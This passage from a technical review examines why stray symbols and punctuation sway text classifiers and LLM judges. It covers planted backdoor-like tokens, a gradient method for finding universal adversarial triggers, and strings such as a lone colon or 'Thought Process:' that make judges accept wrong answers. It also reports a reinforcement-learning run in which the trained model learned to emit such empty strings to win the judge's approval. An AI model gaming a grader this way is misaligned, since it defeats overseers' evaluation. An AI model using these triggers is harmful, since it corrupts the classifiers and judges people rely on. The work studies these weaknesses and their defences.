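| 40,000 | 20,400 | 51% | 4.0 | 0.04 |

The symbol in the last row definitely correlates with the label but is almost useless to an attacker. The symbol in the first row might be useful, but the training data is not enough to be sure that its correlation is real.

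### Whether one token should predict the label

Gardner and colleagues hold that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single token and the label is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and a positive label, because the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a competent reader knows this and judges the whole context. They concede that the word is useful evidence if the goal is only to classify ordinary reviews accurately.

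They blame the correlations on the way people create data, which they model as rejection. A writer starts with texts in which the token is equally common in both classes, then discards a fraction r of the negative texts that contain it and draws replacements. The positive share among texts with the token becomes

share = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 1/3, the share is 0.60. For example, if a writer has 240 positive and 240 negative drafts with the symbol and throws out 80 of the negative ones, 240 positive and 160 negative drafts remain. Collecting more data in the same way keeps the share at 0.60 but raises z, so correlations are easier to detect in larger datasets. Hiring more writers weakens the correlation only if their habits differ.

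Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that correlations arise without any such bias. His example is a small grammar that produces sentences like "the pizza was delicious". All three parts of the sentence could be unrelated to the sentiment only if reviewers liked pizza and sushi equally often and half of all positive reviews used a negation, as in "wasn't disappointing", and no real collection of reviews meets these conditions.

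Eisenstein also proposes asking whether changing the token would change the correct label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment, so a classifier that relies on "pizza" will fail where tastes differ. The sentiment does reverse when "delicious" becomes "disappointing". Both "pizza" and "delicious" can correlate with the label, and telling which correlation is a problem requires knowledge of the task.

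*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a similar distinction using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing a feature changes the correct label, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it produces the label. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. Punctuation in a review is the paper's example of a feature that is neither.

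I find these objections convincing for words, but they hardly apply to meaningless symbols. If a tilde adds nothing for the reader, no competent judgement depends on it, whether or not one depends on a word like "amazing". An exclamation mark is a less clear case.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal. Developers can make a meaningless symbol equally common in both classes without losing meaningful signal, provided they don't discard many useful texts to do it.

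### Correlations in real datasets

Gardner and colleagues applied their test to SNLI, whose three labels are entailment (implication), contradiction and neutral. Many words passed the threshold. Some have an obvious connection with their label, such as "nobody" with contradiction. But the two words most strongly associated with neutral were "for" and "to", which carry almost no information about how two sentences relate.

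Together, such clues let a model predict labels much better than chance. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small model that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With both sentences, it reached 89.4%.

To test whether models associate individual words with labels, Gardner and colleagues gave them one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The predicted probability of the label was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data, the difference was 2.2 points, but they also used a different model. They warn that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show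 how a model treats the words in context.

All punctuation was removed before the SNLI tests, so these results are not direct evidence about symbols. Still, it is reasonable to guess that symbols correlate with labels in the same datasets, given the results with "for" and "to".

### A correlation in the data may go unused

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) checked whether classifiers use the correlations in their training data. They had a language model propose surface patterns, then used a statistical test to select ten that correlated with labels in MNLI, the other implication dataset. For each pattern, they had a language model rewrite texts to remove it while keeping the meaning, and measured how far the predicted probability of the associated label fell.

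BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although that pattern multiplied the odds of contradiction by 10. The symbol in the worked example would multiply the odds of "positive" by only about 1.5. So a strong correlation between a pattern and a label doesn't show that a classifier uses the pattern, and two models trained on the same data can use different patterns.

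A test of 13 patterns based on sentiment words in film reviews found that BERT used none of them. BERT probably does use words like "superb", but the test had to preserve each review's label when rewriting it. It therefore probably replaced one favourable word with another, which would leave the prediction unchanged. The test covered one training run of one model. It casts little doubt on the idea that a classifier could rely on a symbol, because a symbol can be deleted without being replaced.

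### Planted correlations

Experimenters can avoid the uncertainty about natural data by planting a correlation themselves. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, did this with models of up to 24 billion parameters. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model by training a small set of added weights. In one experiment, every training text of one class contained a single date at a random position. The researchers then put such a date into all 25,000 test texts:

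| Training | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date planted in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

Like a backdoor trigger, the date moved predictions for texts of both classes towards the label the date had appeared with in training. Country names and HTML tags also worked as planted tokens, and their position in the text hardly mattered.

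Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training don't solve the problem, though their figures are a little more encouraging. With many planted tokens, the smallest model's accuracy was 20.1 points higher on test texts with the tokens than on clean ones after 500 training steps, and 5.3 points higher after 30,000. The gap may have narrowed partly because a model that already gets most clean texts right has little left to gain from the tokens. Having a language model paraphrase the texts cut the success rate of manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing removed exclamation marks and markup effectively but tended to keep dates and country names.

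A stray symbol is unlikely to have anything close to a perfect correlation with a label. Mateos Salles and colleagues measured how much uncertainty about the label remains after learning that a text contains a given token. For most tokens in the IMDB film reviews, nearly all of the uncertainty remained. The symbol with a 60% share would leave 0.97 of the original 1 bit, so it would look like any other uninformative token.

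In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted imperfect correlations between features and labels, and distinguished three ways such correlations can arise. The label can produce the feature, as when pleased reviewers type more exclamation marks. A common cause can produce both, as when a website attracts enthusiasts and its software leaves odd characters in their text. The correlation can also come from how the collector chose the texts. In one setup, a token inserted throughout the text agreed with the label in 70% of the texts from one source and 90% from another. They also made 20% of the labels wrong, to make the words a less reliable guide to the label.

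They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which adds a penalty for each source:

total loss = sum over sources of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss)²]

The slope measures how the loss on that source would change if all the classifier's scores were scaled up slightly. If a token agrees with one of two labels 70% of the time in one source and 90% of the time in another, its ideal weight is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the first and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single weight suits both sources, so relying on the token incurs a penalty, and λ controls its size.

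When the researchers reversed the correlation in the test texts, the invariant method beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and cause, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. When the correlation stayed the same, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. They trained only a final layer on top of a fixed DistilBERT, so a classifier can learn to use a token without any change to the token's own vector. The method would not penalize a symbol with a 60% positive share in every source, because the symbol would look stable.

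### Universal triggers

A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that pushes many different texts towards a chosen label. Eric Wallace and colleagues published an efficient way to find one in 2019, for an attacker with access to the model's internals:

1. Put three arbitrary words in front of a batch of texts that don't belong to the target class.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target label with respect to each trigger word's vector.
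3. Multiply every vector in the vocabulary by this gradient to estimate which replacement would lower the loss most. Make the replacement and repeat.

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, showed in 2021 that a single text can often replace the batch of texts used to find triggers. The single-text version reached at least half the success rate of the original in most cases, and on one set of film reviews 16 of its 21 trigger tokens matched the original's. The triggers evidently depend more on the model than on the texts used to find them.

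Many of the trigger tokens used against LSTMs and convolutional networks came almost entirely from the target class in the training data. The most relevant one here is "hellip", the HTML name for the ellipsis character, presumably left over from web pages. It appeared 80 times in the news articles, always under "Business", which gives z = 15.5 against the 25% expected with four topics. The search selected this token even though nobody had planted the correlation. Li and colleagues report its effect only as part of a trigger, not on its own.

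They found no such pattern for small networks built on self-attention, the mechanism that transformers use. On the film reviews, adding any of the five words most closely tied to the target class flipped up to half of the convolutional network's predictions but none of the self-attention networks' predictions. A word can raise a class's probability by several points without changing the predicted label, so this result does not necessarily contradict the results for ALBERT on SNLI.

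### Signals inherited from pre-training

Some of the signal seems to come from before the task data. Li and colleagues built their classifiers on three sets of pre-trained vectors: FastText, GloVe and BERT's output vectors. They kept these fixed, so that training on reviews could not put label information into them. Then they took triggers found on one model and tried them on others. The table gives the average success relative to triggers made for the target model itself, with 1 meaning equally successful:

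| Trigger found on an LSTM with | Reviews | On FastText models | On GloVe models | On BERT-based models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | Yelp | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| GloVe | Yelp | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| BERT | Yelp | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| FastText | SST-2 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| GloVe | SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.36 |

The models for each dataset learned from the same reviews. Changing the vectors still made a large difference on the Yelp business reviews, which suggests that the reviews alone don't determine which tokens steer a classifier. On SST-2, which contains film reviews, triggers transferred easily between FastText and GloVe, so models don't always need to share the exact vectors. Triggers made for BERT-based models had low success rates to begin with, which makes the figure of 1.36 less impressive than it looks.

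Meaningless symbols probably affect the classifier because pre-training gives similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts. Training on reviews then leads the classifier to associate the direction of the vector for "superb" with the positive label, so any token whose vector points partly in that direction also pushes the prediction toward positive. In a simple linear classifier where "superb" adds 1.5 to the margin, a token with a component one-fifth as large in that direction adds 0.3, even if it never appeared in a training review.

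Li and colleagues measured the transfer of words, so the idea that stray symbols become associated with a label in the same way is conjecture. They also note that another 2021 study found the opposite, that the architecture matters more than the vectors, though that study attacked each text separately.

### Tokens rarely seen in training

A symbol might also steer a classifier because its vector is poorly fitted. Training starts with random vectors and adjusts them as tokens appear in the texts. A rare character may get so few useful adjustments that its vector stays close to its random starting value. If the character is also missing from the labelled texts, fine-tuning changes the layers that process its vector without correcting their response to it.

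The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own entry in GPT-3's vocabulary. In 2023 users discovered that GPT-3 often answered with an unrelated word when asked to repeat it. The usual explanation is that the username was common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model.

A token with a random vector could give a classifier label information by accident. A random vector of 768 numbers has a typical cosine of 1/√768, or about 0.04, with any fixed direction, including the one that separates "positive" from "negative". This is small, but an attacker who tried 1,000 such tokens could expect the best one to reach about 0.12. Because the token has the same vector in every text, it could also shift the classifier toward the same label on many of them.

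This calculation treats the classifier as linear, but BERT isn't linear. None of the studies described here measured the shifts of under-trained symbols on labelled texts. The idea is most plausible for unusual Unicode characters. It can't easily explain an effect from commas or full stops, which appear in nearly every text a model trains on.

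## Label information gathered at punctuation marks

A comma always starts with the same token vector, but every layer of a transformer mixes in information from the surrounding text. After a few layers, the comma in "A thin plot, but the cast is superb." may contain information about the thin plot. If a classifier collects information at punctuation marks, a symbol could affect its prediction even when the symbol is equally common in both classes.

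### How attention moves information

Attention computes three vectors for each token, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query (q) with the key (k) of every token it can draw on. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values:

weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / sum of the same expression over all those tokens

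output = sum over those tokens of weight × value

Here d is the length of a key vector. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

In GPT-2, Llama and most other large language models, unlike in BERT, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that the full stop is therefore the earliest position where information about the whole sentence is available, which makes it a natural place to store that information.

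### Sentiment at commas and full stops

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) provides the evidence that models store sentiment this way. The researchers studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of left-to-right models, and looked for a direction in the models' vectors that separates favourable words from unfavourable ones. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector of negative adjectives from that of positive adjectives. How far a token's vector points along this direction indicates the sentiment at that position.

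To test whether punctuation matters, researchers gave Pythia short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and each story breaks off at "John feels very". The margin is the score for "excited" minus the score for "nervous".

The researchers then ran the model on a version with the preferences reversed and copied some of the value vectors from one run into the other. They kept the attention weights fixed because the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the altered commas.

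| Values they swapped | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| The phrases about parties, including their commas | −75% |
| The words before the commas only | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

The commas contributed about as much as the words that state the preference. But because the weights were fixed, the experiment measures what the commas pass on, not how well the model could perform without them.

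In another version, each statement of preference ended with a full stop, and the researchers added irrelevant sentences after it, about hats and bicycle rides. They compared the effect of swapping the full stops with the effect of swapping the phrases before them:

| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect of full stops / effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
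| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 extra tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases. This suggests that a model relies more on the stored summary as the original words get further away. Tigges and colleagues call the result a first step, and they tested only four lengths of filler in one kind of story. The wording of the story also seems to matter a lot, since the commas in the first experiment had a ratio of 0.97 without any filler.

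Another test used real one-sentence film reviews, with "Review Sentiment:" added at the end. It included only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| What they removed | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, at every token | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Random directions, at every token | Over 99% | Under 1% |
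| Each comma's whole vector, replaced with the average comma vector | 81% | 17% |

Removing sentiment at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, and removing it everywhere lowered accuracy by 38. Tigges and colleagues therefore attribute nearly half of the effect to commas. Measured by the margin, the commas' share is about a quarter (18 out of 71). Either figure is large for a mark that expresses no sentiment. The random directions also show that a small arbitrary change to Pythia's vectors does little harm, so the losses are not just a result of changing the vectors.

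Sentiment also collects at ordinary words. In templated reviews that end "Conclusion: This movie is", the smallest GPT-2 gathered sentiment at the word "movie" in that phrase and read it from there. In the party stories, Pythia also used the repeated name near the end. A symbol might therefore collect sentiment because of its position rather than because it is punctuation.

### What else punctuation stores

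In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a similar pattern for truth. They gave Llama-2 the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true or false. Replacing the vectors at the statement's last word and full stop with those from the same prompt about Toronto moved the answer towards "true". Those two tokens are the same in both prompts, so their vectors could differ only in information from the city's name. This pattern depended more on the context in the largest Llama-2 model.

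A full stop's vector can hold much more than one fact. McCoy and colleagues took this vector from seven language models and trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding sentence from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect at every layer they tested. Typically, the network also reconstructed more than 85% of word lists and more than 50% of complex sentences exactly. An exact match required the right words in the right order, so "The poet helped the spy" would have counted as wrong.

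This shows that the information is present at the full stop. But as McCoy and colleagues point out, the separate network did the reconstructing, so the model itself might never use that information.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, ran a similar test on every token in passages from Wikipedia. Punctuation marks and words such as "the" were the easiest tokens from which to reconstruct the preceding text, and nouns were among the hardest. The researchers also deleted all punctuation from two sets of test questions. Four models lost between 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and between 2.9 and 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text.

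The bigger losses on long texts fit the idea that the models store information at punctuation marks for later use. But deleting punctuation also removes sentence boundaries and gives the models text unlike most of their training data, and either change could cause the same losses.

In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether punctuation stores information from earlier text. They let each token in Llama-3-8B attend only to the first few tokens, the nearest 256, and all earlier punctuation marks and line breaks. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.2% on a set of maths problems and from 65.7% to 64.7% on MMLU. When they also hid the distant punctuation, and allowed more nearby tokens so that the model kept about as much text in memory, accuracy on the maths problems was 70.9%. Keeping tokens at fixed intervals instead of punctuation also worked less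 well.

The fixed-interval result is good evidence that the model stores more information at punctuation than at arbitrary tokens. It is only weak evidence about short reviews, though, because a 20-word film review fits easily within the nearest 256 tokens, so the model could still attend to every word.

### How much models depend on it

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* that the importance of punctuation varies widely between models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and Gemma to answer logic questions with the label "true", "false" or "unknown". In a typical prompt, Harry is tall and tall people are round, and the question is "Is Harry round?" The models reached 93% to 96% accuracy.

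The researchers then set vectors to zero in one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the vectors at the full stops and question mark, those marks were necessary in that layer. If accuracy stayed high when they zeroed all the other vectors, the marks were sufficient.

| Model | Parameters | Layers where the marks were sufficient | Layers where they were also necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
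| GPT-2 | 124 million | Several, including all of the last five | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 billion | First and last | 1 of 24 (the first) |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

The GPT-2 result is less striking when one looks at the two marks separately. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient. Full stops were necessary only in the first five layers, and were not sufficient there. The question mark ends the prompt, and a classifier built on GPT-2 usually bases its prediction on the last token. If this one did, the question mark's vector would be necessary in the late layers simply because of its position, and a word in that position would be just as important.

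Another experiment avoids this problem by changing only the first full stop. Chauhan and colleagues replaced its vector with one from a different prompt, then asked about a fact from that prompt to test whether the vector carried it. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that fitted the other prompt was a little over 20% for most layers but about 60% for layer 4. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had little effect on Gemma at any layer.

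They suggest that Gemma differs because it can process longer texts or because it learned partly by imitating a larger model. The three models differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right. McCoy and colleagues could reconstruct sentences from the full stops of a much larger and newer Gemma, so the information may be present without much affecting the answer. A developer can't assume that a finding about punctuation in GPT-2 applies to another model.

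### BERT's attention to punctuation

Many of the attacks described earlier target BERT, which is not a left-to-right model. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) showed that BERT's deeper attention heads attend heavily to full stops and commas. Punctuation and BERT's special tokens often took more than half of a head's attention. This pattern looks like the same kind of storage.

However, a token's effect depends on the size of its value vector as well as its attention weight. For example, a token with 40% of the attention and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.04, while a token with 10% of the attention and a value vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.10. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) took both factors into account and found that full stops and commas generally contributed little. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) found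 that some of the attention cancels out when multiplied by the values, and that the rest weights punctuation differently. A head may attend to a full stop mainly when there is no useful information to collect.

This is evidence against the idea that context gathered at punctuation marks explains the effect in BERT. BERT also has less need to store a summary at punctuation marks, because it has a classification token for storing one. But small contributions from each head could add up over 12 layers, and a small shift is enough to change the label of a borderline review.

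### From existing marks to inserted ones

All these studies examine marks that belong in the text. Training data contains a huge number of sentences with commas at the ends of phrases, so a model could easily have learned to store information there. The data probably contains very few film reviews that end with a stray tilde. The experiments also change the contents of an existing position, whereas an attacker adds a new position.

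The effect of a new token on one head is easy to calculate if the other tokens' vectors stay the same. If the symbol receives a share a of the attention, every other weight shrinks by the factor 1 − a, so

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × value of the symbol

Suppose that each vector is a single number for sentiment, that the old output is +1.0 for a positive review and −1.0 for a negative one, and that the symbol gets 10% of the attention. The result depends on what the symbol carries:

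| Symbol's value | Positive review | Negative review | Push | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0 in both) | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The review's own sentiment (+1.0 and −1.0) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| An exaggerated version (+1.5 and −1.5) | 1.05 | −1.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Praise more than criticism (+2.5 and −0.5) | 1.15 | −0.95 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| The same positive value everywhere (+2.0 in both) | 1.10 | −0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

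A symbol that accurately gathers the sentiment of its text has no push. It either leaves the prediction unchanged or makes it more confident, whereas an attack aims to change it. Gathered context can therefore explain label information only if the gathering is uneven, as in the fourth row, where the symbol picks up praise more readily than criticism. None of these studies tested for such unevenness.

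A symbol can more easily mislead a classifier if it collects information from only part of the text. Suppose a review begins "A thin plot" and then praises a superb cast. In a left-to-right model, a mark inserted after those words can draw on the complaint but not the praise. If later tokens attend to the mark, the complaint counts twice. An attacker could exploit this in a mixed review, but would have to choose the mark's position for each text.

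Padding can also have a simpler effect on a classifier that reads the last token, because it changes which token is last. If someone types an asterisk after the final full stop, the classifier reads the asterisk's vector instead of the full stop's. The training data may not have included reviews that end in an asterisk, so the output could be poor even if that vector contains information from the whole review. BERT doesn't have this problem because it reads from a fixed token at the front.

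*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on inserted symbols. It tests language models with a long string of slashes between their general instructions and a maths question. The models did slightly better with the slashes. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 72.3% to 74.6% on one set of problems, and Llama-3.1-8B from 41.8% to 42.1%. Each slash received very little attention, but together they reduced the attention to the original words. Shi and colleagues describe the result with an equation like the one above, in which the old output shrinks and the slashes add nearly the same vector each time.

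The slashes came before the question, so in a left-to-right model they couldn't have gathered anything from it. Inserted symbols can evidently change how a model processes words without gathering information about them. If the vector they add points towards one label, it could push every text towards that label, as in the last row of the table. This is speculation, because the experiments measured maths answers, not a classifier's margins.

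### Tests that would separate the explanations

A symbol could push predictions towards a label because of a correlation in the training data or because it gathers context, and a symbol inside a word could do so by breaking the word up. Each explanation makes different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the symbol or its surroundings. Nobody seems to have run the following tests together on a symbol known to steer a classifier, so the predictions are inferences:

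| Test | Training correlation | Gathered context | Word fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed the classifier the symbol alone | Margin moves towards the usual label | No consistent move, as there is nothing to gather | No move, as there is no word to break |
| Move the symbol | Same direction everywhere, though the size may vary | Direction depends on the words it can draw on | No effect between words; inside them, depends on the word and the cut |
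| Retrain with the correlation removed | Shift shrinks or disappears | Shift remains | Shift remains |
| Give the symbol a random vector | Consistent direction disappears | Shift may change, but still depends on the surrounding words | Most of the shift remains |
| Stop the symbol from attending to other tokens | Shift remains | Shift disappears | Most of the shift remains |

Feeding in the symbol alone is the easiest test to run, but the input is even less natural than the one-word texts that Gardner and colleagues used. The experimenter should compare the symbol's margin with that of an empty text, since a classifier may favour one label even without evidence.

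Moving the symbol is most informative in a left-to-right model, because a symbol placed before the review can't carry information from it. If the symbol shifts the margin as much before the review as at the end, information gathered from the review is unlikely to be the cause. A different symbol, moved in the same way, would again serve as the control.

Retraining takes more work, because the experimenter would need the repeated training runs described earlier, both with and without the correlation. The result is also easy to misread, because a shift that survives could still come from an association learned in pre-training, which balancing the reviews would not remove.

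The experimenter replaces the symbol's entry in the lookup table with a random vector. This does not change the tokenizer, so a word split by the symbol stays in the same pieces. The experimenter needs to try many random vectors to see whether the push toward a label has disappeared, because any one of them may favour a label by chance. The result is harder to interpret when the push comes from context the symbol gathers. The symbol's query depends on its vector, so a random replacement also changes which words the symbol gathers information from.

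The most direct way to test whether the symbol gathers information from other tokens is to stop it from attending to them. The experimenter sets the symbol's attention weights on all other tokens to zero in every layer, but lets those tokens attend to it as before. The symbol then has only its own vector to pass on. Replacing the symbol's vectors with their average, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas, would not be enough, because the average can still contain gathered information. In the example where the symbol gathers praise more strongly than criticism, the average of +2.5 and −0.5 is +1.0, which still produces a push of 0.10.

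## Punctuation and LLM judges

Most experiments with symbols use small classifiers such as BERT, but developers now give many classification jobs to large language models, including grading other models' answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM judge broadly as a language model that evaluates one or more samples in a given context, so a judge may also score or rank several texts. The tests with punctuation mostly cover a simpler case, in which the judge sees a question, a reference answer and one response, and says whether the response is correct. Some judges accept a lone colon as a correct answer to most questions.

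### The margin of a judge

A yes-or-no judge is a binary classifier, although nobody added an output layer to make it one. A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it multiplies each of these by its final vector for the text so far, h. Comparing the scores for "Yes" and "No" gives

margin = score for "Yes" − score for "No" = (w_yes − w_no) · h

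*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) uses the same formula with the sign reversed. The formula has the same form as the margin in BERT, but a judge's output weights come from learning to predict text, whereas BERT's come from labelled examples. The judge's prompt specifies what "Yes" should mean.

A string makes the judge accept a wrong answer if it raises that answer's margin above zero. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. If a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the margin also depends on that reasoning.

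### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem while training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers, the larger Qwen2.5-72B judged them against reference answers, and training made the accepted answers more likely. During one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

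The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It replied "Thought Process:" and nothing else to 94% of them, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The judge accepted about 90% of the replies.

They then tested ten answers without content. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five benchmarks: Multi-subject RLVR (many fields), NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school mathematics) and AIME (competition problems). The general-purpose judges had instructions to answer "No" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

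These are the false positive rates for a lone colon, with the average for all ten answers in the last column:

| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All ten answers, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 77.2% | 80.7% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 64.4% | 85.8% | 84.8% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 66.7% | 90.8% | 86.6% | 49.3% | 66.8% |
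| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 23.2% | 23.1% | 29.6% | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 12.1% | 24.4% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 53.6% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 4.1% | 16.9% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

A low rate on one benchmark does not guarantee a low rate on another. Claude 4 accepted the colon for 1.0% of the multi-subject questions but more than half of the MATH problems. GPT-4o did best on the competition problems and worst on school arithmetic.

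Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA3-70B agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, so they were not simply accepting everything. Their Cohen's kappa scores were 0.88 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A developer who checked either judge only on ordinary answers would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### A colon compared with a blank

The blank space is an answer with no symbol, so it serves as a control for testing whether the colon itself matters. The table shows four contrasting cases. General-Verifier is a small model trained for judging.

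| Judge and benchmark | Blank space | Full stop | Comma | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B, Multi-subject | 76.8% | 70.9% | 79.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, AIME | 17.9% | 48.2% | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 35.9% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 24.4% |
| General-Verifier, MATH | 66.8% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 8.3% |

LLaMA3-70B accepts a missing answer about as often as a colon, so punctuation hardly explains its 77.2%. On the competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepts a mark much more often than a blank, but it treats all three marks alike. The choice of mark does matter for GPT-4o, which accepted the colon for 24.4% of the 1,319 arithmetic questions and the comma for 0.3%, a difference too large to be chance. A colon usually comes before something else, so it might make the answer look unfinished instead of absent, but this is a guess.

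The last two rows also show that punctuation can make a judge more accurate. General-Verifier accepted a blank answer for two thirds of the MATH problems but almost always rejected a full stop.

This experiment differs from symbol insertion. Adding a tilde to a film review leaves the review intact, so the classifier should give it the same label as before. An answer that consists only of a colon is wrong because it has no content, and the judge fails to detect this.

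The experiment also can't show that a colon carries label information, meaning that the colon shifts the margin the same way on texts of both classes. Every answer in the experiment is wrong, so they all belong to the same class.

### Model size, reasoning and voting

Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the false positive rate did not steadily rise or fall with size. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance would predict (kappa of 0.10). The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low again at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed at 32 and 72 billion.

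The researchers suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. If they are right, hiding the question should reduce false positives, and it often did. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

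On NaturalReasoning, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge can't solve a question that isn't in its prompt, so most of the errors there must have another cause. Hiding the question is also impractical when a grader needs it to decide whether differently worded answers are equivalent. The researchers recommend hiding the question only for mathematics.

Asking the judge to reason first was even less reliable. Zhao and colleagues had judges explain their comparison step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority verdict. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on the multi-subject questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised its rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to 95.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the GSM8K rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The researchers changed the prompt and the number of verdicts together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

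Voting isn't reliable here because it makes the judge's more common verdict even more common, whether or not that verdict is right. If a judge accepts an answer 70% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 84% of the time. If the judge accepts an answer 30% of the time, the majority accepts it 16% of the time.

Using several different judges may not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites a finding that nine leading judges together are worth about two independent votes.

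### Training a judge on empty answers

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it as a wrong answer. A typical example is just a statement that one needs to find the mode and the median. They trained two judges, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined data and called them Master-RMs.

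The average false positive rate was 0.1% for the smaller judge and 0.8% for the larger one. None of the ten test answers was among the added examples. The smaller judge agreed well with human graders on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

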